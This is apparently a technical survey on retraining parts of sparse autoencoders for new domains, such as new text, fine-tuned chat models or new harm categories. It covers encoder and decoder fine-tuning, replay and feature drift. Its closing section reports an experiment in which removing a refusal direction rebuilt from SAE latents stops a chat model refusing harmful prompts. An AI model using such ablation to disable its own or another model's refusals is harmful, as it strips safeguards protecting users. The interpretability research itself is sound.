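# Adapting sparse autoencoders to new domains: which parts transfer and which must be retrained

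## How a sparse autoencoder works and what changes in a new domain

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that translates the internal activity of a larger network into a short list of active units, then rebuilds the activity from that list. Researchers use SAEs to study language models and image generators because many of the units match something a person can name, such as text in Arabic script or a particular bridge. Training one is expensive. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, ran 40 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) through GPT-4 to train theirs. Many people therefore reuse a published SAE for a new purpose. For example, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) used off-the-shelf SAEs to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests. The new purpose may involve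 text, a model or a kind of harm that was not part of the SAE's training. Adapting the SAE means retraining some of it, or adding to it, so that it also works for the new purpose.

### Activations and latents

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called the activation, for every token in a text. The activation holds the information the model has computed about the token so far. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer model whose activation had 512 entries, one for each neuron in the layer.

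The individual entries are hard to interpret. One neuron in that model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it represents each concept as a direction in activation space, which is a particular combination of many neurons. These directions overlap, but the overlap causes little interference as long as only a few concepts are present at once.

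An SAE is meant to recover those directions. It has many more units than the activation has entries, and training keeps most of them at zero on any given input. The units are called latents here, though papers often call them features. The SAE that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely had 4,096 latents for the 512 neurons. One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. When the researchers set this latent to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters, so the latent tracked something the model used.

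### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Let $x$ be an activation and $M$ the number of latents. In the standard form, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) set out in *Jumping Ahead*, the SAE computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i\, d_i$$

The first line is the encoder. Each latent has its own row in the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$. The encoder takes the dot product of that row and the activation, then adds a bias to get the latent's pre-activation. The activation rule $\sigma$ sets most pre-activations to zero, which gives the sparse code $z$. The second line is the decoder. It multiplies each active latent's strength $z_i$ by that latent's decoder vector $d_i$, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the products to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.

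Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small on average over a large sample of activations:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes codes that use too many latents, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. Sparsity and accuracy conflict because an SAE allowed to use more latents can reconstruct the activation more closely.

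Three activation rules are in common use:

- ReLU sets negative pre-activations to zero and leaves positive ones alone. The penalty $S$ is then usually the sum of the latents' strengths (the L1 penalty), which has the side effect of shrinking strengths that ought to be large.
- TopK, the rule that Gao and colleagues adopted, keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero. It fixes the number of active latents directly, so the loss needs no sparsity penalty.
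- JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold $\theta_i$, sets pre-activations below it to zero and passes those above it unchanged. Rajamanoharan and colleagues pair it with a penalty on the number of active latents.

Suppose four latents have pre-activations of 3.0, 1.2, 0.4 and −0.8. ReLU keeps the first three, TopK with $k=1$ keeps only the 3.0, and JumpReLU with every threshold at 1 keeps the 3.0 and the 1.2. Rajamanoharan and colleagues added the threshold because a pre-activation is often slightly above zero, like the 0.4 here, when its concept is absent. A ReLU encoder can remove these false positives by lowering the bias, but this also weakens the latent's activation when the concept is present. Batch TopK, a variant of TopK, applies the limit across a batch of tokens, so one token can use more latents than another.

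### What each part contributes

The encoder determines when a latent is active and how strongly, while the decoder vector determines what the latent adds to the reconstruction. *BLOCK-EM* (2026), a paper on preventing misalignment during fine-tuning, similarly describes the latent as measuring whether a concept is present at a token and the decoder vector as specifying how the model represents that concept. *From Weights to Features* (2026) defines the decoder vector more precisely, as what a latent adds to the reconstruction per unit of activation. A latent's strength therefore means little without the length of its decoder vector, since halving the strength and doubling the vector leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Under an L1 penalty, training could use this rescaling to lower the penalty without making the latents any sparser, so researchers either hold decoder vectors at length one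 or weight the penalty by their length.

Finding the best sparse code for an activation is a hard search problem even when all the decoder vectors are known, because their directions overlap. Bricken and colleagues point out that the exact problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. The encoder gives an approximate answer in one pass. Training fits the encoder to the activations in the training data, so it can give poor codes for other activations even where the decoder has the right vectors.

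Most authors call the set of decoder vectors the dictionary and each vector an entry. In *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the word for the encoder instead. When they write of freezing the dictionary, they mean freezing the encoder, which other authors would retrain. Here, "dictionary" always means the decoder vectors.

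### Measuring a reconstruction

Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar{x}\|_2^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. An SAE that always returned the average would score 0 and a perfect one would score 1. Some papers report the fraction that remains, the variance unexplained. L0 is the average number of latents active per token, and explained variance means little without it, because a less sparse code makes high values easy.

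Neither number measures whether the reconstruction keeps the information the model uses. To test that, researchers replace the activation with its reconstruction while the model is running and measure the rise in cross-entropy, the model's average error in predicting the next token.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose activations lie at an average squared distance of 200 from their mean and 56 from their reconstructions. Explained variance is then 1 − 56/200, or 0.72. If three tokens activate 40, 50 and 60 latents, L0 is the average, 50. If the model's cross-entropy is 2.1 with its own activations and 2.4 with the reconstructions, the rise is 0.3.

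*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reports fewer than 300 active latents per token and at least 65% of variance explained for SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model. Reconstruction scores can understate how much performance is lost. Some papers measure how much cross-entropy rises when the activation is deleted, then report how much of that rise the reconstruction avoids. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE scores 98.2% on this measure, yet GPT-4 with that SAE's reconstructions in place predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation. The score is so high because deleting the activation does so much damage that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison.

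### Three kinds of shift

The source domain is the data an SAE was first trained on, and the target domain is the data someone wants to adapt it to. The two can differ in three ways that need separate treatment.

In the simplest case new data passes through the same model. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, trained an SAE on educational web pages run through Qwen-2.5-7B, an open language model, and then tested it on other text. The model stayed the same throughout, and so did the SAE:

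| Text | Explained variance | L0 |
|---|---|---|
| Educational web pages (source domain) | 0.719 | 50 |
| UN debates | 0.693 | 56 |
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 47 |
| Russian | 0.455 | 57 |

The SAE loses little explained variance on formal political English but more than a third of it on Russian. The cross-entropy figures from Koriagin and colleagues are harder to use. When the SAE's reconstructions replaced the model's activations, the value was 2.385 on the web pages but only 0.935 on chemistry, even though the SAE explained less of the variance there. They describe the measure as a change in cross-entropy, but values of this size look more like the loss itself, and the chemistry text was presumably easier to predict. Comparing domains requires the increase over the model's original loss on the same text.

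The model can also change while the data stays the same. Developers turn a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into a chat model by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a narrower set of examples. This changes the weights, so the same sentence produces a different activation. Researchers often apply the old SAE to the new model anyway. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) applies an SAE trained on a base version of Qwen3-1.7B to the chat version, and reports latents for apology and polite officialese but none for confabulation, the invention of false answers. A null result like this is hard to interpret because the chat model may have no direction for confabulation, or the base model's SAE may lack a latent for it.

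Others use the frozen SAE to measure how fine-tuning changes a model. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) fine-tunes one small model separately on four tasks and tracks its latents through an SAE made for the original. It argues that because the SAE is frozen, any change in the latents reflects a real change in the model. Such a change does show that the activations differ, but not whether the model now represents a different concept or the old encoder is misreading the same one.

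Moving from a base model on web text to a chat model in normal use changes both the model and the data, because people's messages to a chat model differ from web text. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) separates these changes by testing one SAE in three settings: the base model on web text, the base model on chat logs, and the chat model on chat logs. Comparing the first two settings isolates the effect of the data, and comparing the last two isolates the effect of the model.

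The remaining kind of shift is a new category of harmful content. Xue and colleagues work with image generators, and treat six categories (self-harm, hate, illegal activity, shock, violence and harassment) as the source domain and sexual content as the target. Strictly, this is new data through the same model, but the practical problem differs because examples of the new harm may be few, protection against the old harms must be preserved, and reconstruction matters only as a means to safer output. Their SAE encodes the difference between the activations for a safe prompt and its harmful counterpart, rather than ordinary activations.

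Papers measure success here by the unsafe rate, which they call attack success rate. Xue and colleagues generate ten images per prompt and use two automatic detectors to flag harmful ones. They report both the share of images flagged and the share of prompts with at least one flagged image. For sexual content, these rates were 16.49% and 44.56% on FLUX.1 Dev, one of their two generators, without any protection, so a comparison between papers has to use the same version of the measure.

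### Why rare concepts get no latent

Much of an SAE's trouble in a new domain starts in its original training. Templeton and colleagues found that Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, yet their largest SAE, with 34 million latents, had latents for only about 60% of them. Koriagin and colleagues use the term "feature blindness" for this gap, in which the model knows something that the SAE has no latent for.

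Training minimises the average loss over tokens, so a latent for a concept that appears once in ten million tokens reduces the error on only one token in ten million. A latent that draws a finer distinction within a common topic may reduce the total error more. Templeton and colleagues found that larger SAEs used latents for such distinctions. A single San Francisco latent in their smallest SAE became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

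They also measured how common a concept must be for the SAE to have a latent for it. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, they compared how often each name occurred in a proxy for the training data with whether the SAE had a latent for it. A concept had an even chance of a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents, meaning those that still become active at all. This number can be much smaller than the dictionary size, since about 65% of the latents in the largest SAE were dead, leaving about 12 million live ones. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with around a billion live latents for an even chance of a latent.

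The SAE's training data closely resembled the model's own, so the study cannot separate concepts that were rare in the SAE's data from concepts the model had learned only weakly. The reconstruction may still preserve a concept that has no latent of its own, through a combination of other latents. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. But a combination is much less convenient than a single latent for someone who wants to detect or suppress that one concept.

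### Forgetting, replay and the four views on adaptation

The obvious remedy is to train the SAE further on target-domain data, where the missing concepts are common. This training can cause forgetting, a loss of performance on the source domain. Comparing explained variance, or the unsafe rate, on source-domain examples before and after training measures this loss. The standard way to limit it is replay, which mixes source-domain examples into the new training data. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) describes a mixture of this general kind, in which text about harmful requests, jailbreaks and needless refusals supplies 327 million of the 654 million tokens used to adapt a published SAE.

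Researchers disagree about how much of the SAE to retrain on the new domain. Galichin and colleagues hold that the decoder dictionary stays valid after fine-tuning, while the timing and strength of its latents' activations change, so only the encoder would need adjusting. Xue and colleagues freeze the encoder and retrain the decoder on the target domain. Koriagin and colleagues freeze both and train a second SAE, called a residual SAE, to predict what the first fails to reconstruct. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) argues for domain-specific SAEs, with both encoder and decoder trained on the domain of interest.

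## What retraining one part can and cannot fix

Freezing either the encoder or the decoder of an SAE limits what training the other can achieve. Many of these limits follow from the encoder and decoder equations alone. Arguments in this section without a cited source are derivations from those equations.

### An example with three axes

Suppose activations have three entries and the SAE has two latents. The first latent's strength equals the activation's first entry, and its decoder vector is (1, 0, 0). The second latent's strength equals the second entry, and its decoder vector is (0, 1, 0). There are no biases, and neither latent responds to the third entry.

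The SAE reconstructs the source-domain input (1, 0, 0) exactly. In the target-domain input (1, 0, 1), the third entry stands for a concept that the source data lacked. The SAE encodes both inputs as (1, 0), so it reconstructs both as (1, 0, 0), and the squared error on the target input is 1.

Decoder-only fine-tuning on the target input changes just the first decoder vector, because no other latent is active. Training moves that vector to (1, 0, 1), and the target error falls to 0. But the source input still has the code (1, 0), so its reconstruction also becomes (1, 0, 1), and its error rises from 0 to 1.

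Replay reduces this damage but increases the target error. If source inputs make up 20% of the training examples, a ratio Xue and colleagues also use, the best vector is the weighted average of the two inputs, (1, 0, 0.8). In general, a replay share of $r$ gives a target error of $r^2$ and a source error of $(1-r)^2$, so the two errors cannot both be zero.

Fine-tuning only the encoder can change how strongly the two latents activate, but every combination of their vectors has a zero in the third entry, so the target error stays at 1. Encoder-only fine-tuning can remove the error if the SAE already has a third latent with the vector (0, 0, 1) that is inactive only because its threshold is too high. For example, if the threshold is 2 and the target input gives a pre-activation of 1, lowering the threshold to 0.5 removes the error. The source reconstruction doesn't change because the source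 input's third entry is 0.

Someone could also add a new latent that responds to the third axis and has the vector (0, 0, 1). Koriagin and colleagues similarly add latents with their residual SAE.

| Change to the SAE | Source error | Target error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| Decoder-only, target data alone | 1 | 0 |
| Decoder-only, 20% replay | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Encoder-only | 0 | 1 |
| Encoder-only, with a third-axis latent behind a high threshold | 0 | 0, if the threshold falls |
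| New latent for the third axis | 0 | 0 |

### Training the decoder on fixed codes

With the encoder frozen, every target activation has a fixed code. Let the columns of $X$ be the target activations and the columns of $Z$ their codes. The decoder bias can count as the vector of an extra latent that is always active at strength 1. The sparsity penalty is then a constant, unless it depends on the lengths of the decoder vectors, and training only has to minimise $\|X - W_{\text{dec}}Z\|^2$. This is ordinary linear regression, with the solution

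$$W_{\text{dec}}^{*} = XZ^{\top}(ZZ^{\top})^{-1}$$

*Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) gives this formula as part of the method of optimal directions, an older algorithm that alternates between finding codes for a fixed dictionary and refitting the dictionary to fixed codes. Decoder-only fine-tuning does only the refitting step. It leaves L0 unchanged, so any gain in explained variance comes from better decoder vectors rather than a less sparse code.

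Decoder-only fine-tuning works well when the latents still detect the right concepts but the model represents those concepts differently. If fine-tuning the model has rotated a concept's direction, regression finds the new direction. If a latent's activation is consistently half what it should be, regression doubles its decoder vector.

The formula requires $ZZ^{\top}$ to be invertible. It is not invertible if some latent is silent on all the target data, or if there are fewer examples than latents. Many decoders then fit the data equally well, and the result depends on how training chooses among them. The gradient for a single decoder vector is

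$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial d_i} = -2\sum_n z_{i,n}\,(x_n - \hat{x}_n)$$

where $n$ runs over the examples. If latent $i$ is silent on the target data, every term is zero and its vector keeps its source-domain value, provided the optimiser does not shrink all weights regardless of gradient. *Efficient Dictionary Learning via Very Sparse Random Projections* (2015) uses the same property in its own algorithm, updating each vector only from examples where its coefficient is nonzero. Solving the regression in one step with a pseudo-inverse, the usual substitute when a matrix has no inverse, would be a mistake here. It picks the solution with the smallest entries, which sets the vector of every silent latent to zero and erases what those latents contributed on the source domain.

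Gradient training therefore confines most forgetting to source inputs that share active latents with the target data. The decoder bias is an exception because it affects every input. If training updates both the bias and the first vector in the three-axis example at the same learning rate, each makes half of the correction. The unrelated input (0, 1, 0) is then reconstructed as (0, 1, 0.5), a squared error of 0.25.

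Two design choices complicate the regression. First, many SAEs hold decoder vectors at length one, and *Simultaneous Codeword Optimization (SimCO) for Dictionary Update and Learning* (2011) notes that no closed-form solution is known under that constraint. In the example, the constraint stops the first vector at about (0.71, 0, 0.71), with a target error of 0.17 and a source error of 0.59. Second, the encoder that Gao and colleagues use subtracts a bias from its input that the decoder adds back, so training this bias changes the codes. To keep the codes fixed, the bias must stay frozen too, or the encoder and decoder need separate copies.

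### What a fixed code leaves out

A decoder gives each code exactly one reconstruction. If two equally common inputs have the same code, the best any decoder can do, however complex, is return their average. If the inputs are a distance $\delta$ apart, their average squared error is at least $\delta^2/4$.

Real encoder rows overlap, so a concept with no latent of its own will usually change the code slightly, and regression can use even a small change to reduce error. Suppose the second latent in the example also picked up a tenth of the third entry. The codes would be (1, 0) for the source input and (1, 0.1) for the target input, and changing the second vector to (0, 0, 10) would reconstruct both exactly. But the input (0, 1, 0) would then be reconstructed as (0, 0, 10), a squared error of 101. A large drop in target error can therefore depend on vectors that amplify small differences in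 the code and reconstruct other inputs badly.

### Training the encoder on a fixed dictionary

With the decoder frozen, every reconstruction is still a sum of the old vectors, with new strengths. The best possible code for each input sets a floor on the loss. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, write this floor for a decoder $D$ as

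$$R(D) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\min_z\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|x - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1\right]$$

No encoder paired with this decoder can have a lower loss on the same data, because on each input, no encoder can do better than the best code. The formula is used to study a single idealised concept, but the inequality holds for any data.

The decoder vectors of a real SAE rarely miss a whole axis of the activation space. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the language model Gemma-2-2B with 73,728 decoder vectors, or 32 for each entry in the activation. With that many vectors, an SAE can reconstruct almost any activation if enough of them are active. Sparsity is the actual limit, because the encoder must approximate the activation with only a few vectors.

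This limit matters most for concepts with several dimensions. Months of the year, for example, lie on a ring in the activations of Mistral-7B, another language model. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that if a concept has $d$ dimensions and only $k < d$ latents may be active for it, the number of dictionary vectors needed grows at least in proportion to $(t/\varepsilon)^{(d-k)/k}$, where $t$ is the concept's strength and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. For a two-dimensional concept and one active latent, halving the permitted error doubles this minimum. If such a concept was rare in the source data, the dictionary may have too few vectors for it, and retraining the encoder cannot add more.

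Even on the domain they were trained on, encoders do not reach the lowest reconstruction error their decoders allow. Gao and colleagues kept the decoder and the choice of active latents fixed and searched for better activation strengths for each input. This noticeably improved reconstruction for both ReLU and TopK SAEs. It closed only part of the gap between the two types, which suggests that much of the difference came from which latents were active or from the decoder.

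Encoder-only fine-tuning also needs a sparsity penalty or a TopK rule, because otherwise training can raise explained variance simply by activating more latents.

Korznikov and colleagues tested how much one trained half can achieve when the other half is random. Their JumpReLU SAEs, at an L0 of 160, had these scores:

| What training could change | Explained variance |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.85 |
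| Everything, but decoder vectors had to stay within about 37° of random starting directions | 0.79 |
| Decoder and thresholds, with random encoder weights | 0.60 |
| Encoder, with random decoder vectors | 0.58 |

Training either half alone achieved about 70% of the full score. The experiment involved no change of domain, so the results do not predict how a half trained on the source domain would perform on new data. However, they show that training one half can explain much of the variance even with the other half untrained. A good score after partial retraining is therefore weak evidence that the frozen half suits the new domain.

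### Latents that stay silent

A suitable vector in the dictionary is no help if training cannot activate its latent. For one input, the gradient for latent $i$'s encoder row $w_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i}\,\sigma'(p_i)\,x$$

where $p_i$ is the pre-activation and $\sigma'$ the slope of the activation rule. The slope of ReLU is zero for negative pre-activations, so a ReLU latent that never activates on the target data receives no gradient, even if its vector is exactly what the reconstruction lacks. Suppose the third-axis latent in the example uses ReLU with a bias of −2. Its pre-activation on the target input is −1, and encoder-only fine-tuning leaves it silent. JumpReLU has a similar problem. As Gao and colleagues note, its threshold has no usable derivative and needs an approximate gradient. If that approximation acts only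 near the threshold, latents far below it stay silent.

TopK changes this because it selects $k$ latents on every token, whatever the domain, so target data always provides a gradient for some of them. When training lowers one latent's pre-activation enough to drop it from the top $k$, the next in rank replaces it and begins to receive a gradient. But TopK selects $k$ latents even when none of them fits the input. Decoder-only fine-tuning then moves the vectors of poorly matched latents towards target concepts, which damages those latents on the source domain. A latent that never ranks among the top $k$ on target data still receives no gradient.

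An auxiliary loss is an established way to train silent latents. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents could die during ordinary training. They added a loss that trains the dead latents with the largest pre-activations to reconstruct the error left by the live latents. Combined with initializing each encoder row as a copy of its decoder vector, this kept dead latents to 7% in their largest SAE. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) adapts the loss to a related architecture and explains that it gives dead latents a gradient. Whether the gradient reaches them also depends on the activation function. In *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026), latents with negative pre-activations received no gradient from the auxiliary loss under ReLU. Leaky ReLU, which passes on a small fraction of negative values, restored it.

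In encoder-only fine-tuning, an auxiliary loss could activate a silent latent whose vector matches the missing concept. It is useless in decoder-only fine-tuning, because it would change the silent latent's vector but could never make the latent active. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens. If the training data comes only from the target domain, such as chemistry papers, many latents that work normally on source text could meet that definition, and the auxiliary loss would then retrain them for the new domain. Counting activations on source data as well avoids this.

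### Labels and classifiers

People use SAE latents by attaching labels to them or by training classifiers on the codes. The effect of adaptation on each depends on which part training changed:

| Part trained | Label for what activates the latent | Label for what the latent does | Existing classifier on the codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder | Still holds | May fail | Same output |
| Encoder | May fail | Still holds per unit of strength | May need retraining |
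| Separate new latents | Still holds | Still holds | Same output |

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) draws the distinction behind the two kinds of label by measuring which input tokens activate a latent separately from which output tokens the latent makes more likely. Decoder-only fine-tuning cannot change what activates a latent, because it leaves the encoder unchanged. In the three-axis example, the first latent still responds only to the first entry, but its vector is now (1, 0, 1), so setting the latent to zero to remove the first concept also removes the third. Xue and colleagues freeze the encoder partly to keep the latents interpretable, but this reasoning holds only for labels about activation.

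Even those labels may be incomplete in the new domain. People usually write them after looking at source-domain examples, and the same latent may respond to something else in the target data that those examples did not include. Labels that describe a latent's effects may also be less accurate if the model has been fine-tuned. A frozen decoder vector still adds the same direction to the activation, but later layers may respond to that direction differently.

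Published work supports treating the two kinds of label separately, although it studies ordinary SAEs rather than partially retrained ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier findings that changing a latent can have effects that its activating examples do not predict. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) argues that changing a latent more strongly associated with a behaviour does not necessarily affect that behaviour more.

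*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) measures a latent's effect directly with an output score, which compares how the latent changes the model's predictions with the tokens its decoder vector appears to favour. Steering means changing a model's output by adjusting its latents, and discarding latents with low scores improved it in the later layers of two Gemma models. The score depends on the decoder vector, so it has to be computed again after decoder-only fine-tuning.

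Fine-tuning only the decoder does not change the codes, so a classifier that reads them gives the same answers before and after. Retraining the classifier on target examples may help, but it would help just as much with the old decoder. Giving the classifier the reconstruction instead adds no information, because the reconstruction is computed from the code.

The fixed codes may still be good enough for classification. Korznikov and colleagues tested how well the single best latent could classify properties of a text, such as its sentiment or language. At an L0 of 225, accuracy was 0.70 for a fully trained Batch TopK SAE and 0.65 for one with random encoder weights, compared with 0.50 for guessing. They suggest that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. A frozen source-domain encoder may therefore be useful for classifying a new concept, but training the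 decoder does not improve that classification.

A detector that uses the size of the reconstruction error can get worse after decoder-only fine-tuning. In the three-axis example, the error before adaptation is 0 on the source input and 1 on the target input, so the detector can separate them. After fine-tuning with 50% replay, both errors are 0.25, so it no longer can.

Encoder-only fine-tuning can give a classifier new information, but it also changes the inputs to any classifier already in use. Adding new latents avoids this if they have their own activation rule. If they share a TopK limit with the old latents, they can push some of the old ones out of the top K, which changes the old latents' activations even though their weights stay the same.

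## The view that the decoder dictionary transfers and only the activations shift

Fine-tuning a language model takes far less computation than the pre-training that gives the model its general knowledge. It is therefore plausible that fine-tuning mostly changes when the model uses its concepts and adds few new ones. If so, an SAE's decoder dictionary should remain valid afterwards. Suppose the base model's activation for some text is approximately

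$$x \approx b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

The chat model's activation for the same text would then be approximately

$$x' \approx b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z'_i\, d_i$$

with the same decoder vectors and different strengths. The same reasoning applies to new data passing through an unchanged model, as long as the data combines concepts the SAE has already learned.

Galichin and colleagues call this change in strengths "feature drift". They cite earlier work in which 1,000 examples were enough to turn a base model into a competitive chat model, which suggests that the base model already had the abilities. They also cite studies that found directions for toxicity and for backtracking (abandoning a line of reasoning to try another) in base models, before the fine-tuning that made those behaviours prominent.

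The encoder needs retraining only if its codes no longer describe the activations well. Drift alone does not show this, since a latent that starts to activate on harmful requests may be correctly detecting a change in the model. Most of the evidence comes from SAEs with the encoder and decoder both frozen, so it is better evidence about reusing the whole SAE than about reusing the decoder alone.

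### Early tests on fine-tuned models

In 2024, researchers trained SAEs on the middle layers of several base models and their chat versions, then applied each SAE to the other version. This worked for Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B but failed for Gemma v1 2B, whose base and chat weights differ by an unusually large amount. In the chat version of Mistral-7B, the base SAE's reconstructions gave almost the same cross-entropy as the chat SAE's, although the base SAE used more latents.

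Even the successes depended on leaving out activations with extreme lengths. These made up less than 1% of the total and occurred mostly at line breaks and the start-of-text marker, but the SAEs reconstructed them so badly that including them distorted every average. To fix this, the researchers fine-tuned the base Mistral SAE on 5 million activations from the chat model. With no activations left out, the fine-tuned SAE reconstructed about as well as a chat SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens, and it used fewer active latents.

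That is 160 times less data, so adaptation appears to need little training. But the fine-tuning seems to have updated the whole SAE, so the result doesn't show how well retraining only the encoder would work. The evaluation also used general web text and did not test whether people could still interpret the latents.

Another 2024 experiment applied base SAEs to Mistral-7B fine-tuned on mathematics and Gemma 2B fine-tuned on Python code. Both tests used text from the SAEs' original training data, so only the model changed. Cosine similarity, in the first row below, is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

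| Measure | Mistral-7B, mathematics | Gemma 2B, Python |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of base and fine-tuned activations | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Explained variance, before → after | 0.68 → 0.58 | 0.97 → −10.27 |
| Rise in cross-entropy caused by the SAE, before → after | 0.15 → 0.16 | 0.51 → 4.21 |
| L0, before → after | 83 → 90 | 54 → 85 |
| Average correlation of a latent's activations in the two models | 0.96 | 0.39 |

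An explained variance of −10.27 means that the squared error was more than eleven times the variance of the activations, which is the error from always returning the average activation. The Gemma test was also harder because its SAE was trained on the base model, while the Python version was fine-tuned from the chat model, so two rounds of fine-tuning separated them. Even so, about 10% of the Gemma latents sampled had a correlation above 0.8 between the two models, though the experimenters warned that this could be noise.

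In these two cases, the similarity of the activations predicted whether the SAE would transfer. Measuring this similarity would be an easy first check before reusing an SAE, but two models are too few to establish a rule.

### Feature drift in six models

Galichin and colleagues ran a larger comparison on six models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families, at an early, middle and late layer of each. They trained TopK SAEs with 65,536 latents, 100 of them active per token, on 2 billion tokens of web text run through the base models. To see how well an SAE could do on the new domain, they also trained SAEs directly on the chat models, using 0.5 billion tokens of chat logs.

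Moving a base SAE from web text to chat logs raised its unexplained variance by about 5%, and moving it from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%. The SAEs trained on the chat models did about 9% better than the transferred ones. The paper doesn't specify whether these figures are percentage points or relative changes, and the two readings differ severalfold. The gap might have been larger if the chat SAEs had been trained on as much data as the base SAEs. The Qwen models showed almost no loss, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in the base models' training data.

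Most of the loss therefore came from the new text, not from fine-tuning the model. Chat logs are also only mildly different from the SAE's original training text. Koriagin and colleagues saw much larger losses on chemistry and Russian text with the model unchanged, so good transfer from a base model to a chat model is weak evidence that an SAE will work in a distant subject or language.

Perhaps base SAEs transfer simply because fine-tuning hardly changes the activations. To test this, Galichin and colleagues ran the same web text through the base and chat versions of each model and kept only the tokens for which the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These were 13–17% of all tokens, depending on the layer. On them they calculated two ratios:

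$$\text{ER} = \frac{\text{MSE}(x_{\text{chat}},\ \hat{x}_{\text{chat}})}{\text{MSE}(x_{\text{chat}},\ x_{\text{base}})} \qquad\qquad \text{IR} = \frac{|A_{\text{base}} \cap A_{\text{chat}}|}{|A_{\text{base}} \cup A_{\text{chat}}|}$$

MSE is the mean squared error, $\hat{x}_{\text{chat}}$ is the base SAE's reconstruction of the chat activation, and $A$ is the set of active latents. The explained ratio (ER) was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base activation was. The base SAE must therefore have captured some of what fine-tuning changed. The intersection ratio (IR) was between 0.1 and 0.5, so the two models had between 18 and 67 of their 100 active latents in common.

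An explained ratio below 1 is easy to reach here because the chosen tokens have very different activations, which makes the denominator large. If two activations have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.9, the squared distance between them is 20% of their squared length. A ratio of 0.3 to 0.7 therefore means an error of 6% to 14% of the squared length, and more for less similar pairs.

The intersection ratio has no baseline. Two activations from the same model with equally low cosine similarity might share just as few latents. A low ratio could also mean that the encoder describes the chat activations badly. Galichin and colleagues reject this explanation because reconstruction was only 7–9% worse, but that figure is an average over all tokens, and activations hardly changed for most tokens.

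### The refusal experiment

The better evidence for drift comes from an experiment on refusal. Earlier research had found that a single direction largely controls whether a chat model refuses a request. Removing it from the activations stops the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. Galichin and colleagues tried to rebuild this direction for the chat version of Gemma-2-2B using only decoder vectors from the base model's SAE:

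1. They found the refusal direction by subtracting the chat model's average activation on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones.
2. They ran the same activations through the base SAE and ranked the latents by how much more strongly they activated on harmful instructions.
3. They took the top $k$ latents and looked for the combination of their decoder vectors, with no negative weights, that came closest to the refusal direction.
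4. They repeated the ranking and the fit with latents chosen from the base model's activations.

| Number of latents | Cosine similarity, latents chosen from the chat model | Cosine similarity, latents chosen from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 64 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

Only 5 of the top 64 latents were the same for both models, so harmful instructions activated largely different latents after chat training.

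They then tested whether the rebuilt directions affected behaviour. On 100 harmful prompts, removing the direction built from 64 chat-model latents cut the share of safe responses from 100% to about 10%, the same effect as removing the true refusal direction. Removing the direction built from base-model latents left about 70% of responses safe. On 100 harmless prompts, adding the chat-model direction to the activations caused refusals about half the time, compared with less than 5% of the time for the base-model direction.

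The base SAE's dictionary therefore contained vectors that could control a behaviour the model acquired later. This is a good reason to try an existing dictionary before training another to steer a chat model. But a cosine similarity of 0.51 means the 64 vectors account for only 0.51², or 26%, of the refusal direction's squared length. The remaining 74% may lie along other vectors in the dictionary or directions that the dictionary lacks.

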